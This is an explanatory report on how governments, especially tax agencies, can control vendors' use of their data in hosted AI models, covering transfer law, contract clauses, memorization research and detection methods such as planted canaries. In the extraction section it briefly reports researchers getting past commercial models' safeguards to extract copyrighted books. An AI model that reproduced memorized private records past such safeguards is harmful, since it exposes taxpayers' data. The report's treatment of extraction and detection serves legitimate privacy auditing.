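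The EU's Court of Justice annulled two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data to the US because of US surveillance laws and the lack of remedies in American courts. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current one too. Mondaq's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that the court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

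On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court created a new problem for the framework when it decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework, and EU law requires that oversight to be independent. noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, asked the Commission only to assess whether the ruling affects the framework.

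Officials on both sides defend the arrangement. The American official in charge told Duball's conference audience that the FTC can still enforce the companies' promises. A Commission official said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial part of the framework, not government access to data. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, Propp and Swire (2026) reject the further claim that the ruling destroys the special US body that reviews Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems was preparing another challenge but had not filed it by mid-November.

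The framework matters to the French tax agency if an engineer in the United States opens a prompt log stored in Paris, because that access counts as a data transfer. If the court annulled the framework, the agency could fall back on the EU's standard contract clauses, but it would have to assess US surveillance law itself. Annulment would remove one of the legal grounds on which the vendor's French subsidiary might send the file to its parent, but it would not stop an American warrant.

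### How often orders reach government data

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. He added that Microsoft would contest an unfounded request but would have to comply with a valid one.

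AWS gave similar evidence in 2025. It said that no request since it began counting in 2020 had led it to give the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

These statements are good evidence that such disclosures are not routine. A false statement to the Senate would be a crime, and either company could lose many European customers if a disclosure came to light. But both companies are describing their own conduct, and US law lets them publish the number of intelligence orders they receive only in broad ranges. A lack of reported disclosures in ordinary years is also weak evidence of what would happen in a serious political dispute.

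American investigators rarely need a secret warrant to get French tax records. If they suspected the Lyon landscaper of hiding income from the IRS, they could ask the French tax agency for his file under the two countries' tax treaty. A secret warrant would be more useful for investigating someone the French government wanted to protect, such as an official suspected of taking bribes.

### When a service stops

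In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet*. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court still decided to move to openDesk, an open-source office suite from a German supplier. Dutch lawmakers petitioned their government to move 30 percent of its cloud services to Dutch or European providers by 2029.

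A year later, US agencies lost access to an American supplier. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses by 27 February 2026, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk and gave its own offices at most 180 days to remove the products.

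Civilian agencies had no part in the dispute. If the IRS examiner's audit tool had depended on Claude, the agency would have had to replace the model because of an argument about weapons and surveillance. TIGTA found that IRS cloud contracts lacked parts of an exit plan, which suggests that the switch could have been difficult.

Courts have since given two different answers on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the designation and the order that agencies cut ties with the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

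On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. Unless a higher court reverses it, Lin's ruling lifts the ban for civilian agencies, but Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon.

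The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing certain national security work. European governments have a similar worry about American suppliers. A vendor that runs a hosted model can change or restrict it remotely, and the customer may not notice until a task fails.

### Britain's dependence on American clouds

The UK's spending shows how hard it would be for a government to leave the large American clouds. In the 2023/24 financial year, 95 percent of more than 1,100 public bodies spent money on them, according to Computer Weekly's analysis of data from the procurement analysts Tussell. The share is 99 percent if software that runs on those clouds is included. About £9.9 billion went to the cloud companies and their resellers, 55 percent of what the public sector paid its 150 largest technology suppliers. HM Revenue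 and Customs, the UK tax agency, accounted for £1.01 billion, the second-largest amount after the Ministry of Defence.

The spending figures probably overstate how much was spent on cloud services, because many resellers also sell consultancy. They don't show how many tax records the clouds hold. In a separate survey, *Data dive*, Computer Weekly examined the public internet records of 29 government departments and councils and judged 28 of them exposed to US jurisdiction. The survey measured connections such as email gateways, so it can't show that an American company could read a case file.

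Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, argues in Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* that leaving a supplier takes skilled staff and that the cost is hard to predict. A tax audit tool, for example, may rely on one cloud's login system, document search and model. An agency could copy the tax records to another provider in a week and still need a year to rebuild the tool.

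In *Rewiring the state* (2026), Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with dependence on a few large suppliers, and called reliance on overseas providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit. The technology department told Computer Weekly in February 2026 that digital sovereignty has no single definition and that its own policy was still evolving. According to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026), the competition regulator found that AWS and Microsoft have entrenched market power, but the regulator chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

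### Customer-held keys and local operators

Governments have three main ways to reduce these risks, and they work against different ones.

| Remedy | Compelled access | Withdrawal of service | Dependence on one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency holds the encryption keys | Protects stored copies, but not readable text during inference | No protection | Little change |
| Local company runs foreign technology | Good protection if the foreign supplier has no access | Service can continue for a while without updates | Remains |
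| Agency runs a downloadable model | No outside vendor holds the prompts | The agency's copy keeps working | Lower for the model; remains for chips and skilled staff |

If the French agency alone holds the keys to a stored prompt log, a warrant served on the cloud provider produces only an encrypted file. But the keys don't protect the file during inference, because the provider's machine has to decrypt it for the model. Computer Weekly's *Cloud and data sovereignty caught in a paradox* reports that when the magazine asked AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle about this, they pointed to encryption and customer-held keys but did not address the fact that they mostly process data unencrypted.

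The magazine also argues that a US court could make a provider install a software update that secretly copies the data. It gives no example of this, and such an order would go well beyond demanding an existing log. Confidential computing would make secret copying harder if the agency sent prompts only to software versions it had approved.

France has focused more on who operates the service. Its SecNumCloud certification limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. Bleu, a company owned by Orange and Capgemini, was set up to run Microsoft's cloud software under these rules, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, does the same with Google's. If Microsoft has no access to Bleu's machines, it can't hand over the Lyon landscaper's file when ordered to. The separation has to be real, though, because Bleu's owners also do business in the United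 States, so a US court might have jurisdiction over them.

Bleu would still need Microsoft's updates. Without them, the service could run for some time but would gradually become less secure. Getting access to the strongest models is also difficult, because their developers rarely let others hold the weights. One possible solution is a partnership like the one SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through an SAP subsidiary.

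### Bulgaria's tax agency runs its own model

After a pilot, Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency began introducing BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model, in its central office and seven regional directorates, according to Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model*. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, developed the system, which runs on the agency's own hardware to prevent data leaks. It uses only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

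So far, staff use it to search tax and social security law and get immediate answers. This is much easier to do safely than an audit, because the law is public and staff can ask about it without naming a taxpayer. The agency plans to adapt the system to specialised tasks and connect it to internal processes, and aims to have more than 7,000 employees using it daily. Those uses will be a better test of whether a state-run model can handle casework.

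BgGPT also depends on foreign technology, although it is called a "national model". INSAIT built its first BgGPT model, released in early 2024, on a model from the French company Mistral, and built the versions it released that November on Google's Gemma 2. This creates little risk of compelled access, because neither company receives the prompts. But future versions may depend on whether foreign companies keep publishing good weights.

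How much capability an agency loses depends on which model it can run. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, which is a short delay for a government. Agencies that use restricted clouds have sometimes waited longer than that for new models.

The best downloadable models are very large and need expensive hardware. An agency that can afford only a small model will be further behind the hosted frontier models, although training on Bulgarian law and language may narrow the gap on Bulgarian tax questions. The strongest downloadable models come from China. Running one in Sofia would send no data to China, but the agency would need to test it for political bias and hidden behaviour. US agencies, which face official pressure to buy American AI, would probably have to use a weaker model.

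The agency also takes over work that a vendor would otherwise do. It must buy enough chips for the busiest hour of the filing season, though many will sit idle at night, and it must fix security flaws and replace the model when a better one appears. A badly maintained server in Sofia could expose more tax records to thieves than a well-run American cloud would disclose under a warrant. A small agency can probably manage this work if it uses the model only to search the law. To use its own model for complex audits, it would have to show that the model finds errors about as well as a hosted one and that its staff can keep the system secure.

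## Contract terms that bar vendors from training on government data

An agency that rents a hosted model depends on its contract to control what the vendor does with the records. Location and deletion rules limit where and how long the vendor keeps the landscaper's return, but the vendor could still use it to improve a product in the meantime. Section 6103 gives the vendor little right to use tax records this way. Since 2025, White House policy has also directed agencies to include a training ban in their AI contracts.

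### The White House baseline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires each agency to have a process for controlling how vendors use its data. That process should ensure that contracts "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public inputs and outputs "to further train publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" without the agency's explicit consent. The ban therefore still applies after the contract ends. Vendors should also collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it.

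The memo instructs agencies, so it doesn't bind a vendor until an agency puts these terms in a contract. It applies to contracts for which the agency invited bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency has renewed or extended since then.

The memo does not cover common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. It would probably cover a word processor that people buy mainly for its AI. The document software described earlier, with its new "summarise" button, could fall into either group. The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally.

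The training ban has gaps even in a contract that repeats the memo's wording. A model the vendor uses only internally is arguably not "publicly or commercially available", so the ban may not cover it. The ban also doesn't cover testing a model on the landscaper's prompt, because testing isn't training. The limit on keeping data may prevent some of these uses, because a vendor would struggle to explain why it still needed the prompt after delivering the audit memo.

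### What vendors promise by default

The large vendors' standard business terms already include a version of this ban. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and Google all promised not to train their general models on business customers' prompts and answers unless the customer agreed. The promise covered government customers who bought the business services, but not personal accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, which is another reason to keep examiners away from personal accounts.

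Google's cloud terms barred training or fine-tuning a model on customer data without permission, while OpenAI's business terms also barred using customer content to "develop or improve" its services without consent. OpenAI's wording covers more, because a vendor can improve a product without training a model, for example by studying which prompts produced bad answers.

Bans on training commonly make an exception for feedback. Anthropic's 2025 guidance for business customers allowed it to train on a conversation that a user had sent in through a feedback button. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, says commercial technology licences universally let vendors use customers' ratings, error reports and automatic usage data to improve their products. That is probably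 an overstatement, but an IRS examiner who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad memo could easily give the vendor permission that the agency never meant to give.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use to buy goods and services. In 2026 it drafted a standard clause on AI and government data, numbered 552.239-7001. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. After industry objected, it published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

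The table compares the two drafts. Its account of the June text relies mainly on passages quoted by the Coalition and in BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). BSA is a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental features |
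| Government data | Everything the government enters and everything the AI produces, including logs and anonymised data | Much the same, with account details and email addresses added |
| Ownership | Government owns its data and all custom work; vendor keeps the base model | Same, with some protection for the vendor's existing material |
| Training | No training or improvement of any AI model | No training or improvement of any language model |
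| Other commercial uses | None for advertising, sales, strategy or other business decisions | None for commercial purposes |
| Segregation | Kept logically separate from other customers' data | Still required |
| Deletion | All copies, backups and derivatives, with a written certificate | Same |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every company that supplies the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
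| Foreign components | Banned | Incidental ones allowed if they create no security risk or foreign control |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

The training ban in the March draft covered language models and "other machine learning or AI models". The June draft, as BSA quotes it, names only language models. A vendor might therefore argue that it could train a small fraud detector on the landscaper's bank deposits. The argument would probably fail, because both drafts allowed the contractor to use government data only for listed purposes, such as performing the contract.

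An easily missed exception in the March draft also let an agency and its contractor agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise several paragraphs of the clause, including the one with the training ban. A hurried purchasing officer could have given up the ban in exchange for a discount.

GSA adopted the final clause in late September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It did so through a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing regulation that takes effect without formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and purchasing officers may add it to existing ones. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

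According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, the final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It explicitly covers document and productivity tools, so it could apply to the "summarise" button even if M-25-22 exempts it. The clause does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI unless the purchasing officer decides otherwise. Wiley describes changes to the clause's scope, definitions and subcontractor duties, but none to the training ban.

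GSA wrote the clause for its own government-wide contracts, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. The clause therefore applies automatically to the examiner's tool only if the IRS buys the tool through one of those contracts. If the IRS signs its own contract instead, its lawyers have to write equivalent terms.

### Seven uses of one prompt

Suppose the examiner has sent the landscaper's return and bank summaries to the model and received the audit memo. The vendor could now use the exchange in several ways. One is distillation, in which it would train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one's answers. The table covers each use under the vendors' 2025 business terms, under a contract that repeats the wording of M-25-22, and under the June draft.

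| What the vendor does | Default vendor terms | M-25-22 wording | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the exchange to the training data for its next general model | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Trains a smaller model for sale on the audit memo | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Trains on the exchange after the examiner clicks "thumbs down" | Some vendors allow it | Barred, unless the agency has explicitly consented | Barred |
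| Trains an internal misuse detector on the prompt | Depends on the misuse terms | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| Uses the prompt to test new versions of the model for all customers | Depends on whether the terms cover "improving" | Not barred as training; the retention limit may apply | Barred |
| Counts how many IRS prompts contain bank records, to plan a product for accountants | Often allowed | Not barred as training | Barred if the counts reveal how the IRS uses the tool |
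| Records processing time to decide how many chips to buy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three sets of terms bar the first two uses and allow the last. They differ on the uses in the middle of the table, where the vendor can truthfully claim that it didn't train its general model on the prompt.

M-25-22 requires the agency's explicit consent, and an examiner who clicks "thumbs down" because of a wrong date probably lacks the authority to give it. The June draft avoids the question of who can consent by forbidding the vendor to improve its system with any feedback that contains government data and confidential information. The simplest precaution is to remove the feedback button from the examiner's tool.

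Training a misuse detector on government data is harder to rule out because it could benefit the agency. A detector that mistakes an examiner's question about hidden cash for a plan to evade tax would probably make fewer such mistakes if the vendor trained it on the false alarms. But the vendor would then be using a taxpayer's file to build a system that serves all its customers. The agency could instead write a few hundred invented examiner questions and give those to the vendor.

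It is easy to overlook prompts that the vendor keeps as test questions. These prompts never change the model's weights directly, but engineers may read them repeatedly and use the answers to choose between models. A related problem is that a vendor with access to an agency's own test data could tune its model to pass. Under M-25-22, the vendor should not have access to that data when the agency tests a model independently.

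GSA had the most difficulty fitting usage counts into its definitions. The June draft excluded technical data such as processing times if the data revealed no government information or "government usage context". BSA complained that the latter phrase was vague enough to cover almost any measurement. The final clause defines the phrase. A record has government usage context if it exists because the government used the model and reveals how the government works, or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. Records can meet this test together even if none does alone.

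One entry showing that an IRS account sent a prompt at 10:14 reveals very little, but a month of entries showing a sudden rise in prompts about landscapers' cash deposits could reveal an audit campaign before the IRS had contacted anyone. The test closely follows a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, she welcomed the greater clarity but said there was still much to do.

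For tax records, section 6103 closes most of the gaps in the table whatever the contract allows, and an agency's consent under M-25-22 couldn't override it. The contract still gives the IRS a claim against the vendor if something goes wrong, and it protects records that are not return information, such as an internal staffing plan.

### Passing the terms to subcontractors

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If an integrator sells an audit tool to the IRS and buys access to the tool's model from a developer, the developer has made no promise to the IRS. Federal contracts deal with this through flow-down terms, which the main contractor must copy into its agreements with subcontractors.

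The June draft had four sets of flow-down terms, one for each role in the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms could reach companies with no part in the government contract. An integrator could show that it had complied either by passing the terms down or by having each company sign a statement that the company had implemented them.

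Industry groups replied that integrators lack the bargaining power. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said the major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't sign statements for individual contracts. It suggested that GSA negotiate with the developers itself and publish a list of those that had accepted the government's terms. BSA added that a new law will restrict the Pentagon's power to impose clauses on commercial subcontractors. A developer could then face different terms depending on which department placed the order.

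GSA accepted part of this argument. Under the final clause, contractors must pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that publishes a model and never sees a prompt therefore has no obligations to the government under the clause. Nvidia had asked for this kind of rule, and Will reports that its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

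The bargaining problem is real, but it is a weak reason to relax the terms for tax records. Under the 2007 regulation, a developer that refuses the main contract's safeguards can't lawfully receive the landscaper's file. The integrator could instead use a sealed copy of the developer's model on a cloud provider's machines, if the provider accepts the terms.

The clause's priority over vendors' own terms has a similar limit. According to Wiley, the final clause overrides conflicting commercial agreements, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. If an IRS administrator clicks "I agree" on an update that permits the use of data for product improvement, the contractor can't rely on that consent. But if the developer's separate agreement with the integrator allows the same use, the developer may be within its rights, and the IRS would have to pursue the integrator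 for breaking the clause.

### Deletion certificates

Both drafts required the contractor to delete all government data when the contract ended and to certify this in writing. The duty covered copies, backups and "derivatives", as well as any models customised for the government. The June draft allowed the purchasing officer to authorise exceptions.

Cloud providers don't usually delete backups one customer at a time. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained that automated systems copy data to several places and delete it on a fixed cycle, and that a lawsuit may require the provider to keep some of it. It asked GSA to let backups expire on the normal schedule, provided nobody used them in the meantime. BSA warned that inputs can also end up in usage logs that FedRAMP requires providers to keep.

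The request about backups is reasonable if the certificate discloses the delay. If the contract for the audit tool ends on 30 June and the provider's backups last 35 days, a certificate of complete deletion signed on 1 July would be false. A better one would list the systems the vendor has already cleared, give 4 August as the date the last backup expires, and name every subcontractor that has confirmed its own deletion. It would also identify anything the vendor must legally keep.

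BSA told GSA that a company can't practically isolate or remove particular data from a model it has already trained. BSA was objecting to strict deletion rules, but its point is also the best argument for a strict ban on training. If the vendor had trained a model on the landscaper's return, it could delete the file but couldn't honestly certify that it had deleted every derivative unless it also withdrew the model.

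### The dispute over a full ban

Software companies objected most strongly to losing data they use to run their products. BSA argued that the June draft did not explicitly allow companies to use government data for security, and that companies need usage records to detect attacks and prevent failures. If every technical record from a government account counted as government data, a provider might have to rebuild systems that many customers share. Some companies might instead offer the government a separate product that they update less often.

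The security argument is sound for records such as failed logins, which a provider needs to protect the agency. The final clause partly addresses this argument by excluding "technical system-level generated information" from the government's data outputs. It also lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies access government data, but only as far as the contract requires.

BSA also asked for a much broader permission that would let contractors use the government's prompts and answers to improve their services if this either benefited only the government or did not identify the government or reveal its confidential information to others. The second condition would protect the IRS better than the landscaper, because a vendor could remove every reference to the IRS from the prompt and still have a detailed description of the landscaper's business, debts and sister. Deleting names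 would not take the file outside section 6103 either, under the Supreme Court's *Church of Scientology* decision.

BSA also worried that the ban on improving models for "any commercial or non-commercial purposes" would stop a vendor from customising a model for the government that supplied the data. The wording is loose enough to support that reading. But both drafts provided for custom models and reserved them for the government's exclusive use, which would make little sense if nobody could build them. An agency that wants a model trained on its own audit files should say so in the contract and, for tax records, make sure nobody uses the model outside tax administration.

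The rules on foreign components raised a different problem, because developers routinely build models from other models through fine-tuning and distillation, and the documentation often doesn't list all the earlier models. BSA argued that contractors couldn't trace every foreign contribution. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA had already replaced March's outright ban with a preference for American products. The final clause goes further by not requiring contractors to pass the foreign-control rules down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. These rules do little to prevent training on government data, because the developer of a downloaded model receives no prompts.

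Contractors also worried about cost. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence for the government and its protection of contractors' intellectual property, but PSC (2026) still asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance duties. None of these comments included an estimate of what the training ban alone would cost. For vendors that already promise not to train on business data, the extra cost should come mostly from the wider restrictions on feedback and usage records and the paperwork to show compliance.

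Privacy advocates were more positive about the final text. Will reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement on the drafts and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The case for strict terms is especially strong for tax records. The landscaper had no choice about filing the return and will never see the contract, while a vendor that loses a small source of training data can replace it with synthetic returns or files from customers who agree to share them. A ban on any "improvement" is also easier to apply than a ban on training alone, because the agency doesn't have to prove which technical process the vendor used. However, some errors will take longer to fix. If the model keeps misreading a certain schedule on scanned returns, the vendor can't collect the failures from its logs, so IRS staff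 will have to reproduce the problem with invented figures and send those.

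## What a model retains from training data, and how misuse could be detected

If a vendor broke its training ban and trained its next general model on the landscaper's return, someone might later recover parts of the return from the model's weights, even after the vendor had deleted the file. Vendors copy weights to every data centre that serves the model, and engineers train copies further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) to make new models. Each copy could carry whatever the original had stored.

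### When a model has memorized a record

A model sometimes learns a training passage well enough to reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training sequence as memorized if the model gives it an unusually high probability. The sequence is extracted only if someone gets the model to write it out. A model can memorize a record that no known prompt brings out, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the vendor left the record out of training.

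A correct completion doesn't prove memorization either, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly completed ten-token endings for about 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.8 percent of passages outside that data. A correct Social Security number is much better evidence, because almost nothing in the surrounding text predicts it. A model that writes the right nine digits after the landscaper's name was almost certainly trained on them.

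In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied what makes models more likely to memorize training data. They trained models with one and eight billion weights on web text, after inserting biographies and other passages up to 256 times each. Models memorized a passage more when it appeared more often, and the larger models needed fewer copies. Models memorized less when the same number of copies was mixed into more web text, and they forgot passages that appeared only early in training. When a biography appeared 16 times in the smaller training set, someone who knew most of its details could get the larger model to pick the missing one from a list almost every time. This worked much less well for someone who knew only the person's name.

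Tax records are repetitive. A taxpayer's Social Security number appears on every year's return, several schedules and forms from banks. A prompt log can add more copies, because chat software commonly resends the whole conversation with each new question. Ten questions about one return could leave ten copies of it in the log.

### Evidence from commercial and fine-tuned models

Researchers had extracted training text from language models by 2021 and from ChatGPT by 2023. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards. Most of their experiments, which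 covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10 percent or less.

The study shows that a commercial model can store long passages and that its safeguards may not prevent it from reproducing them. But all four models are now old, and copies of a famous book appear all over the web, so the study is much weaker evidence about a tax return that appeared only once in the training data.

Fine-tuning is riskier for an individual record, because the training set is smaller. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a missing address or number. One Llama model gave the right answer 16 percent of the time after five copies, 64 percent after ten and 95 percent after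 20. A Gemma 3 model was right only 8 percent of the time after 20 copies, but 62 percent after 50.

Noor and colleagues had trained their models to write out personal details. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that appeared only in the training inputs, not in the outputs the models were trained to produce. The models still memorized some of these names. In German hospital records, how often a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the models produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models rarely memorized them.

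In tax work, a model trained to write audit memos is more likely to reproduce a taxpayer's name than one trained to sort returns into risk categories, because its training involves producing text that contains names.

### Testing whether a vendor used a record

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest version checks whether the model assigns the record an unusually high probability. Researchers score a test by how often it ranks a record from the training set above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

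Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to evaluate one of the strongest known membership inference tests. For each target, the test used 128 reference models, some trained with a given record and some without it. Under typical training conditions, it still scored below 0.7. An outside auditor would do worse, because someone testing a single deployed model can't train reference models, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes. Wei and colleagues tried tests that don't need reference models. On their largest model, these scored between 0.52 and 0.57 for biographies that appeared once in the training data, and nearly 1 for those that appeared 64 times.

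Even a high score would not be enough to accuse a vendor. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the accuser must also know how often the test would flag an innocent company. To find out, the IRS would need to test a version of the same model trained without the landscaper's return, but it can't retrain the vendor's model. It could compare the return with others filed after training ended, but those would have different dates and tax thresholds, which alone might make them less predictable to the model.

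### Planting invented taxpayers

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting randomly chosen data in advance. The IRS could invent a taxpayer, assign them an identity number picked at random from a secret list of 10,000 that the government has never issued, and include that number in some prompts. When the vendor releases a new model, the IRS would measure the probability the model assigns to each number on the list. If the model had not been trained on the planted number, the chance of that number ranking first would be at most one in 10,000. In general, the chance that a planted item ranks in the top *k* of a list of *N* by luck is at most *k*/*N*. This holds however the vendor trained the model, as long as the choice was random and the number reached the model in no other way.

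The method works only if the model memorizes the marker. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides some evidence that it can. A rare token added to a conversation that appeared once in training left a detectable signal, while standard tests on ordinary text found none. The IRS would also need the model's token probabilities, which not every vendor reveals. A vendor that removed identity numbers before training would also remove the marker, and could still use the rest of the return.

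Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, reword documents so that secret pairs of words occur together more often than usual, then count those pairs in text the model writes. This method doesn't need the model's probabilities. They detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs, with the false alarm rate capped at 5 percent. The IRS can't reword a taxpayer's return, but it could mark a collection of invented files.

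Detection is harder if the vendor uses prompts in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to ratings of its answers, because this tends to change the model's style more than what it knows. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) put markers in documents and gave better ratings to answers that responded to the markers in an odd style, such as with a particular string of emojis. They simulated 100 training runs on each of two datasets, and half of the runs broke the rule against training on documents. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the test detected 67 percent of the violations on one dataset and 60 percent on the other.

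Even the better of those results is too weak to support an accusation by itself. If 50 of 1,000 vendors broke the rule, a test that accurate would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag 95 honest ones. The marked conversations also made up 1 percent of the training data. To match that share, the IRS could need hundreds or thousands of rated conversations, which it would have to run from test accounts that kept the feedback button.

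### Inspecting the vendor's pipeline

The IRS could get a more direct answer by using its right to inspect the vendor's premises. Inspectors could trace which storage systems feed the training data, search that data for the agency's prompts and check who approved each training run. Planted taxpayers help here too, because inspectors can search the data for an invented name even if no model has memorized it.

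| Method | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Little, because nobody knows the false alarm rate | Almost nothing |
| Extraction of a real record | The model trained on it, if the text is too long or random to guess | Only that this attempt failed |
| Planted record | The vendor trained on the marked data, with a known chance of error | Only that the marker left no detectable trace |
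| Pipeline audit | Which records went into which training run | The vendor complied in the systems inspected, if its records are complete |

Of these methods, only a pipeline audit can give good evidence of compliance. But it depends on honest records, and might miss an engineer who copied a prompt log to an unlisted machine. Combining an audit with planted records makes the most sense for the agency, because the vendor doesn't know which taxpayers are invented.

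### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one taxpayer can affect a model. Let D be a training set that includes the landscaper's records, and D′ the same set without them. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set S of models that training could produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) forces the two probabilities closer together, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

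Leaving δ aside, access to the model can multiply the odds someone assigns to the landscaper's records being in the training set by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a person who started at even odds could reach at most 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and even odds could become 99.97 percent. A person who started at 1 percent could reach 2.7 percent at ε = 1 and 97 percent at ε = 8.

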